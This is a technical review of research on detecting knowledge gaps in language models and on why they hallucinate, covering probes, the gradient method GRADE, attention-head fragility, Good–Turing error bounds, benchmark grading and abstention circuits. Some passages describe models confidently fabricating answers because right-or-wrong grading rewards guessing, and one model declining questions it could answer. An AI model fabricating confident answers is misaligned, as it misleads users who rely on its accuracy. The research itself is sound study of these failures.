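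In their comparison of models from different families, the facts unknown to both models in a pair made up 75% to 91% of those unknown to at least one. A probe might therefore predict a particular model's failures well by learning which questions are hard for models in general. Training a probe on Llama's activations to predict Gemma's failures would test this. If that probe did as well as one trained on Gemma's own activations, the signal would not be specific to what Gemma has stored.

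To separate familiarity from knowledge, researchers could ask many questions about each of a few hundred well-known people and calculate the probe's AUROC separately for each person. The name would be equally familiar in every question about the same person, so a probe that detects only familiarity would score about 0.5. If a probe scored much higher, researchers would still need labels that distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it fails to recall.

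## Can gradients or disturbed attention measure missing knowledge?

When engineers train a model, they compute a gradient, which shows how the error on an example would change if each weight changed slightly. The weights should need to change more for a missing fact than for one they already hold. GRADE, a method by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to a trained model by computing a gradient for a question without updating any weights, then checking the gradient's structure for signs of a knowledge gap.

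Wang and colleagues chose gradients over activations because activations also reflect features of the prompt that have little to do with the knowledge needed to answer it. When they plotted the last layer's activations for one set of questions, prompts with a retrieved document formed a separate group from those without one, but right and wrong answers overlapped.

### How GRADE calculates its score

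GRADE works on the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer. Many researchers believe models store most of their facts in these blocks. For each token $t$, the block computes a list of activations $h_t$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$. GRADE uses the gradient for $W$.

Calculating a gradient requires a loss, the quantity that training would reduce. GRADE has one version that runs before the model answers and one that runs afterwards. The first uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities $p_j$. The second uses the negative log-probability of the answer $y$ that the model gave to the question $q$:

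$$L_{\text{before}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad L_{\text{after}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

The gradient of either loss is a sum over tokens,

$$g = \sum_t \Delta_t h_t^{\top},$$

where the error signal $\Delta_t$ shows how the loss would change with the block's output at token $t$.

GRADE then projects the gradient onto the space spanned by the tokens' activations. If $H$ is a matrix with one row of activations per token, the gradient's coordinates in that space are

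$$A = gH^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{\dagger},$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The gradient is already a combination of the tokens' activations, so the projection removes nothing. For a short question and a block with thousands of neurons, the tokens' activations are usually linearly independent, and substituting $g = \Delta^{\top}H$ then leaves $A = \Delta^{\top}$. The activations cancel out, and the remaining steps measure how many different directions the tokens' error signals point in.

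The standard count of such directions is the rank, the number of singular values above zero. (Singular values measure how much of a matrix lies along each independent direction.) Computers need a cutoff to decide what counts as zero, and in one example from Wang and colleagues moving the cutoff from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised the rank from 269 to 299. They use the stable rank instead, which gives less weight to small values. With the singular values of $A^{\top}A$ in descending order, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the formulas for the two versions are

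$$\text{srank}_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \text{srank}_{\text{after}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_1^2}.$$

The second formula in the paper has $\lambda_i^2$ as its denominator, which would make every term equal to 1. This is presumably a misprint for $\lambda_1^2$.

A gradient matrix with singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 4. The first formula gives $(4+2+1+1)/4 = 2$, and the second gives $(16+4+1+1)/16 = 1.375$. Singular values of 40, 20, 10 and 10 would give the same results, so the stable rank ignores the size of the gradient. This weakens the link to the original idea, because a question that needs a tiny update can score the same as one that needs an update ten times larger.

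GRADE divides this stable rank by the stable rank of the activations, calculated in the same way. If the activations had a stable rank of 8, the first result above would become a ratio of 0.25. The division is meant to correct for prompt length, since longer prompts raise both ranks. On HotpotQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B could not answer even with a retrieved document, prompt length had a correlation of 0.59 with the rank of the activations, 0.36 with the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 with the ratio.

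Finally, a small neural network uses the ratios from all the layers to predict whether the model can answer the question. In the version that runs before the answer, the last layer's ratio depends only on the activations. Only the final token's output in that layer can affect the next-token prediction, so the layer has a single non-zero error signal, and the gradient's stable rank is 1 for every question.

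### How well it predicts wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested GRADE on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled ten answers to each question, or five for mathematics. For most datasets, they labelled a question answerable if at least 80% of the answers were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were, and discarded the rest. The table gives AUROCs for Llama. Align-P is a probe of the model's activations before it answers.

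| Dataset | Entropy of the answer | Align-P | GRADE before answering | GRADE after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.643 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.691 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0.728 | 0.506 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.496 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| MATH | 0.704 | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

GRADE, measured before the model answers, had a higher AUROC than every baseline in the main comparison for 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets. The exception was Gemma on GSM8K, where entropy reached 0.794 and GRADE 0.783. In an additional comparison on Llama, simple agreement between sampled answers also scored higher than GRADE on HotpotQA, at 0.825 against 0.810.

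Some of the baselines look weak. On MMLU, Align-P classified 76% of Llama's questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.506, which could happen if most questions had the same label and it gave that label to nearly all of them. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.899 on TriviaQA with the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above GRADE's 0.895. Their classifier combined activations with token probabilities and 20 sampled answers, and it reached 0.894 even without the activations. The labels and set-ups differ, and GRADE needs far less computation because it doesn't use sampled answers once its classifier is trained. But the comparison suggests that gradients are not necessary for a score this high.

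GRADE was fairly stable when another model paraphrased the questions. The accuracy of the version that runs before the model answers changed by 0.4% to 8.1% of its original value, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.7% to 15.8% for Align-P. GRADE's AUROC was less stable on some datasets, changing by 10.1% on TriviaQA and 8.3% on HotpotQA.

For this test, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions where paraphrasing didn't change whether the model answered correctly. They did this to hold the label fixed, but it removed the most useful cases for separating missing knowledge from error. If a new wording turns a wrong answer into a right one, the weights have not changed, so a measure of missing knowledge should give both wordings the same score, whereas a good predictor of errors should not.

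They also tested GRADE on different kinds of prompts from those it was trained on, switching in both directions between short and long prompts and between prompts with and without a retrieved document. It had a higher AUROC than Align-P in 10 of 12 comparisons. On HotpotQA, for example, GRADE scored 0.842 and Align-P 0.673 when trained on prompts without documents and tested on prompts with them. This transfer is useful for detecting errors but less clearly useful for detecting missing knowledge, because a model given the answer in a document can succeed whether or not its weights contain the fact.

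The version of GRADE that runs before the model answers did best on simple factual questions, but its accuracy fell considerably when Wang and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, or the reverse, although both datasets consist mostly of questions about single facts. The version that runs after the answer transferred better between datasets.

Another test used 500 questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE flagged 72.6% of them, Align-P 67.5% and entropy 32.8%, while agreement between samples flagged none. Because the set included no correct answers, a detector that flagged every question would have scored 100%. To show that GRADE can pick out confident errors, the test would also need questions that the model answers correctly and just as consistently.

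### What the gradient can reveal without the right answer

Neither of GRADE's losses includes the correct answer, so neither gradient shows what the model would have to learn. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 60%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. The table shows which way a small training step would push each answer's score under three losses.

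| Loss | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (GRADE before answering) | +0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| The model's own answer, Sydney (GRADE after answering) | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| The correct answer, Canberra | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

Training on either of GRADE's losses would make the model more likely to answer Sydney. Only the third loss would teach it the correct answer, but calculating that gradient requires knowing the answer already. If the model gave Sydney a probability of 99%, the gradient from its own answer would shrink to 0.01, even though the model would need a larger correction than before.

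The gradient could still contain indirect evidence of a gap, since a weakly stored fact may produce a different pattern of error signals from a well-stored one. But if the ratio measured how much knowledge is missing, we would expect it to be consistently higher or lower for unanswerable questions. Wang and colleagues found only marginal differences at any one layer, and the layers that best separated the questions varied. The classifier learns a pattern across layers from answers labeled right or wrong.

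These labels do not separate encoding failures from consistent recall failures, so a high AUROC cannot show which GRADE detects. GRADE's highest score for Llama was on MATH, where wrong answers often come from a mistake in a long derivation, so the gradient pattern seems to predict several kinds of failure. A more direct test would score GRADE only on wrong answers, using passage completion to identify which facts the model has stored.

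*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) describes a related method that uses gradients with even less connection to the fact in question. It calculates how the weights would have to change for a model to begin its reply with a fixed word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately". It then compares each question's gradients with the average gradients for questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined, and trains a classifier on the similarities. Across four sets of questions and 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86.

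The choice of reply made little difference, with accuracy varying by less than two percentage points across all 12 combinations of replies and reference groups. Kamat and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is robust. It also means that a gradient can predict errors without containing any information about the missing answer. The signal could reflect the question's topic or difficulty. On TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier did nearly as well with other models. Comparing this method and GRADE with a similar classifier trained on the same labels would show how much the gradients add.

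### The size of the gradient

The training labels may do much of the work in both methods. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, derive a score that needs none. They ask how much the probability of an answer would vary across other plausible settings of the weights. For small changes, the variance is approximately

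$$g^{\top}\Sigma g,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the answer's probability and $\Sigma$ describes how the plausible weights vary together. Nobody can calculate $\Sigma$ for a large model, so they assume that all weights vary equally and independently. The variance is then proportional to $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the squared size of the gradient.

On small synthetic problems, where an accurate reference calculation is possible, this score ranked inputs similarly to the reference, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 for classification. Averaged over four language models on TriviaQA, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.69.

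Confident errors are one difficulty for gradient-based scores. With only two possible answers, the gradient of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$. The square of this factor is 0.0625 at 50% and about 0.0004 at 98%, so if nothing else changes, the score is about 160 times lower for the confident answer. A model that is 98% sure of a wrong answer therefore gets a low score even if its weights hold no evidence about the fact.

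Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors don't always coincide with disagreement between plausible weights. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 on the same TriviaQA questions, well below its results in several other studies, so the set-up may also have made detection harder than usual. GRADE avoids the problem of small gradients by ignoring their size, but its much higher AUROC comes from a trained classifier, so the two results don't show whether structure or supervision explains the improvement.

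A supervised classifier trained on one model's scores may fail on another model. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on their scores from three models and applied it to the fourth, it did no better than chance. In some cases, the relationship between gradient size and correctness reversed.

### Disturbing the attention heads

Another way to look for weak support inside a model is to disable parts of it and see whether the answer changes. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, do this with attention heads, which copy information between tokens. They reason that a well-supported answer should survive the loss of a few heads because several carry the information behind it, whereas a fragile answer may depend on one or two.

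The model first answers normally. The method then switches off each of the 32 attention heads in one layer with a probability of 15%, so about five at a time, and recalculates the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It repeats this with 40 random selections and uses mutual information to measure how much the predictions disagree. Suppose a model gives Paris 90% and Lyon 10%, and that 30 of the 40 disturbed versions give the same probabilities while the other 10 reverse them. The average prediction is 70% for Paris, with an entropy of 0.61 nats, and each version has an entropy of 0.33 nats. The difference, 0.29 nats when calculated from the unrounded values, is the fragility score. The score would be zero if all 40 versions gave the same probabilities, even though the model's original confidence would still be 90%.

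The main version of the method reduces the score when competing tokens, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", have similar meanings. It then averages the scores over the tokens of the answer.

Kim, Ji and colleagues expected fragility to predict errors when the answer is in a passage in the prompt, because attention heads have to find and copy it. They expected it to predict errors less well when a model answers from memory. The table gives their results for Qwen3 4B. The rejection score measures how much answer quality improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 1 means the best possible order, and 0 means a random one. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting errors from fragility after removing what the answer's probability and entropy already explain.

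| Dataset | Passage in the prompt? | Rejection score, fragility | Rejection score, answer probability | AUROC of what fragility adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | Yes | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| CoQA | Yes | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.50 or 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | No | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The two figures for SQuAD come from different random selections of heads. On BabiQA, a set of simple synthetic stories, the model was wrong on 31% of its confident but fragile answers and 10% of its confident and robust ones. In some of the confident errors, most disturbed versions repeated the model's wrong location (such as the bedroom), while a few gave the right one (the garden).

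These datasets differ in much more than whether they include a passage, so Kim, Ji and colleagues also asked the same 5,000 SQuAD questions with and without their passages. With the passages, the rejection score for fragility was 0.034 below that for answer probability, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% interval −0.078 to +0.010). Without them, it was 0.054 below, a significant difference (95% interval −0.088 to −0.021).

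This matches their prediction, but it is weak evidence that removing the passage made the signal worse, because the deficit grew by only 0.02 and the intervals overlap heavily. Removing the passage also cut average answer quality from 0.867 to 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model got most of the questions wrong. The difference in what fragility adds supports their explanation better. Its contribution was clearly above chance in most of the tests with passages, across two sizes of Qwen3, but at chance on TriviaQA for both sizes.

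Answers from memory were the most fragile. When Kim, Ji and colleagues switched off the eight most important attention heads for each of the most fragile tokens, the predicted token changed in 63% of cases on TriviaQA, compared with 25% to 43% on the datasets with passages. But measuring this fragility did not help identify errors once the answer's probability was taken into account. Kim, Ji and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks store facts and the attention heads extract them, so disabling heads disturbs the extraction whether the stored evidence is strong or weak. If so, an answer from memory may be fragile even when the fact is well stored, because the model's recall of it is precarious.

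Fragility seems better suited to checking whether a model has drawn its answer from a supplied passage, and answer probability to questions without one, though answer probability also only predicts errors. A signal from the MLP blocks does not necessarily measure missing knowledge either, since GRADE uses one and still predicts failures on mathematics problems and on questions with documents. A more direct test would disturb MLP neurons and attention heads in the same layer, using facts that researchers had deliberately included in or omitted from the training text. If disturbing the neurons separated the stored facts from the omitted ones and disturbing the heads did not, that would be good evidence that the neuron signal is specific to stored knowledge.

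## Why does a model answer when the knowledge is missing?

A model whose weights hold no information about a person's birthday could output "I don't know", but many models give a date instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

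Models answer when they lack the knowledge partly because of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and partly because of how developers train and grade them afterwards.

### Facts that training text states once

Suppose someone has read every statement of a birthday in a model's training text. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, predicts how often the next such statement will concern a person not yet mentioned. It uses the share of birthday statements that are about people mentioned only once. This works because, if we remove one statement at random, the person it concerns is missing from the remaining statements exactly when it was the only statement about them.

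Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements for pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". They call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and they define the singleton rate as

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{number of singletons}}{N},$$

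where $N$ is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer in one fixed format, and that no pattern in the text helps predict that answer. It also assumes that each person comes up in users' questions with the same relative frequency as in the training text.

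Now suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so in round terms a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full formula is less impressive at this size:

$$0.2 - 0.005 - 0.903 - \delta < 0.$$

The minimum error rate is informative only if it is above zero. With a singleton rate of 20%, this requires about 330,000 statements, even if $\delta$ is zero. With 100 million statements, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the minimum error rate is about 18% minus $\delta$.

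The singleton rate also depends on whether the 10,000 refers to people or statements. If it is the number of people, and the 8,000 who are not singletons appear ten times each, the text contains 82,000 statements and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The bound applies to the share of questions a model gets wrong, and most questions are about people the text mentions often.

A model could memorise all 2,000 of those singleton birthdays and still be wrong about people its training text never mentioned. The singleton rate estimates the share of future questions that will be about such people. Those questions are knowledge gaps in the strictest sense, because training gave the model no evidence about the answers.

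### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

The bound limits errors only for models with a small $\delta$. For birthdays, $\delta$ is calculated from every answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. It is the difference between how often the model produces those answers and how often they occur in the kind of text it was trained to imitate.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays needed to answer 80% of the questions and has no evidence about the other 20%. Suppose also that the text it imitates always gives a date. The table compares three ways of handling the unknown birthdays, leaving out the small terms in the bound.

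| Response to unknown birthdays | $\delta$ | Error rate | Minimum error rate under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses spread evenly over all 365 dates | 0 | about 20% | about 20% |
| Always "I don't know" | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Always one arbitrary date for each person | about 20% | about 20% | about 0 |

The model that abstains answers "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the text, so it is badly calibrated and the bound permits an error rate of zero. The model that settles on one arbitrary date is just as badly calibrated, but it is still wrong about nearly every unknown birthday. A model must be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but a miscalibrated model can also make confident errors.

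Pretraining works against both departures. If $\delta$ is above zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the high-probability answers together would reduce the training loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$. Later training may not keep it small. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

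Some researchers, including Xu and others (2024), have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable "only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates anything, but it is a poor model of language. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by Kalavasis and others and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

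The bound also doesn't explain why models often invent references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala expect few books and articles to appear only once in the training data, because authors, institutions and indexes all list them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of the invented references, since the weights must encode much else besides titles.

Real facts are also less arbitrary than the proof requires. A model can often guess a footballer's nationality from the name, so its error rate on players it has never seen could be well below the singleton rate. The bound also does not cover recall failures. It is better for explaining why pretraining produces guesses about one-off details than for estimating how many wrong answers a finished chatbot will give.

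Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between errors, singletons and calibration. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers can train a model to abstain after pretraining, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine grade each answer, or each part of one, only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with fabricated details.

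Right-or-wrong grading gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can never score less than an abstention. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

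A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% |
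|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.) The rule works only if $p$ is accurate, because a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still guess too often, whatever the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some human exams do. They tested this with four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tried to reduce guessing by having the model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they conflict.

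| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the remedy | Score with a penalty of 1, not mentioned | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The remedy reduced errors for every model but also lowered accuracy, because it sometimes discarded correct answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, the remedy raised every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

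The last two columns come from the models without the remedy. Stating the penalty raised every score although the weights were the same, so some of the guessing depended on the instructions. But the models remained overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Models can also decline questions that they could answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 evidently did under the ordinary prompt. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for a best guess and promised credit only for right answers, though some of the extra right answers may have been lucky guesses.

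This experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing guesses. It provides less evidence that such scores made models guess in the first place, since Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different grading rules. That claim is still plausible, because training can also reward guessing. For example, Yang and colleagues used a right-or-wrong reward to improve recall, and this reward favours guessing over abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right.

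Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties also have a practical weakness. Users seldom say how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model that abstains well when a prompt states the penalty may misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Examples of good answers can also teach a model to guess. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "1931" when asked what year an obscure bridge opened. If the weights already hold the fact, the example teaches the model to state what it has stored. If they don't, training can reduce the loss by making the model memorise the date, but it can also make the model more likely to give a specific year when asked about other unfamiliar bridges.

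In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and others tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it lacked. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, this can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. The increase probably comes later because the model quickly learns what form the answers should take, before it starts to memorise the new facts.

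This suggests matching the training examples to what each model knows. Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Meta did something similar with Llama 3. Meta looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and generated refusals to train it on. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

The difference may be detectable in the models' activations. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, Kazei's probe of Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether the model's answers were right 21 to 25 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier that used only the questions. That margin was 5.7 times the margin for Qwen3-1.7B on one dataset and 2.2 times on the other. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that refusal training caused the larger margin.

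Refusal examples can also train a model to withhold facts it has stored, if it failed to recall them when the developer tested it. The results of *Knowing but Not Saying* suggest that fine-tuning may make stored facts harder to recall, so new wrong answers don't always mean that the model has learned to guess about missing facts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same facts before and after fine-tuning, using both recall questions and passage completion.

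### Components that favour answering or abstaining

A model that has learned to abstain still either answers or abstains each time. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a default "can't answer" response that features for familiar names can suppress. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tried to find which parts of each model determine it.

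They measured the choice just before the model generates its first token. They collected the tokens with which models begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

where each $z$ is the highest score that any token of that kind receives. A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25, which made its top answering token about 26 times as likely as its top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

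The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models' activations carried some information about which questions they could answer. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, and this share ranged from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of answerable questions. A general push towards abstention would therefore reduce mistakes on unanswerable questions but add mistakes on answerable ones.

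The margin is the sum of the contributions from each attention head and MLP block, plus a small fixed part. To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each one's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Most gates moved with the pressure. The components whose gates resisted it made up the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP blocks.

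Components labelled as promoting commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those labelled as promoting abstention. In every model, the first 60% to 70% of the layers contained more than twice as many commitment components as abstention components, but the totals across all layers were nearly equal. The running total of the margin similarly rose until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether or not the model finally abstained. It then fell sharply when the model abstained correctly. When the model answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90% and fell too late to change the outcome.

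Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have a signal to abstain from such questions but answer anyway because the correction arrives late and is too weak. Their amplification experiments partly support this. Moderately strengthening the abstention components reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying the commitment components' output by 10 nearly eliminated mistaken abstentions, whereas multiplying the abstention components' output by 1,000 still left many unsupported answers.

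Removing the commitment components switched 31.7% of the decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, although we would expect their removal to make the models abstain more. The labels may explain this, because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it promotes answering overall. Suppose a component adds 1 to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 3 on unanswerable ones. The method would label it as promoting commitment, yet removing it would make the model more likely to answer the questions it should decline. Some of the "commitment" components may therefore be responsible for much of the models' abstaining, so the running totals are better evidence than the labels for the account of early commitment and late correction.

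A small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions nevertheless decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin alone, and cut mistaken abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its average AUROC was 0.864, compared with about 0.757 for a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit.

None of the three datasets isolates knowledge missing from a model's weights. KUQ contains questions with no definite answer, which no amount of training text would settle. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that lacks the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing a supporting document. In both cases the information is absent from the prompt but might be in the weights. A model could do well on all three datasets by recognising kinds of question and gaps in a text. Nguyen and colleagues describe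 the errors they study as failures of control rather than knowledge, and they leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday. It is still an open question whether the same components respond to a fact that training never supplied.

### No common feature for wrong answers

In a November 2026 study, Kazei used questions closer to ordinary knowledge gaps. The 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were public before the models' training cutoffs, and events after the cutoffs. One of the obscure facts is that Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. When asked who won, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor.

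That model answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 were about events after the cutoff. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about later events named a year, and Kazei had written many of them to provoke refusals, so the model was probably responding to recent dates rather than detecting that it lacked a fact.

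Kazei then looked for directions in the activations that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Pushing the activations towards refusal made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the same opening without changing the activations worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how the reply begins rather than what the model can recall.

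Kazei found no comparable signature for wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. No feature of the model's sparse autoencoder concentrated the signal for wrong answers, and no token was characteristic of them. Kazei interprets this to mean that a wrong answer comes from the model's ordinary process for answering, with the fact missing. If this is right, a detector that looks for an active "I am guessing" feature will find nothing, and it would have to look for a weak or absent trace of the fact.

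The result comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one dictionary of features. The search could miss a signal that is spread over many features or that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But the result agrees with the weak results that Patel and colleagues got from error-only features in two larger models.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests commercial and open models, measures guessing on factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

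$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or no answer.

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 4%.

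A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrong and gives partial answers or abstains on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. The table compares it with an invented small model that answers few questions.

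| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 10% |
| Incorrect | 12% | 4% |
| Partial or not attempted | 9% | 86% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Incorrect as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 29% |

The invented model has by far the lower hallucination rate, but it fails on 90% of the questions, and its definite answers are more than twice as likely to be wrong. Real small models also reach low rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first on an earlier one, at 1%. Models of this size store far fewer facts than the largest ones, so their low rates must come from often declining to answer.

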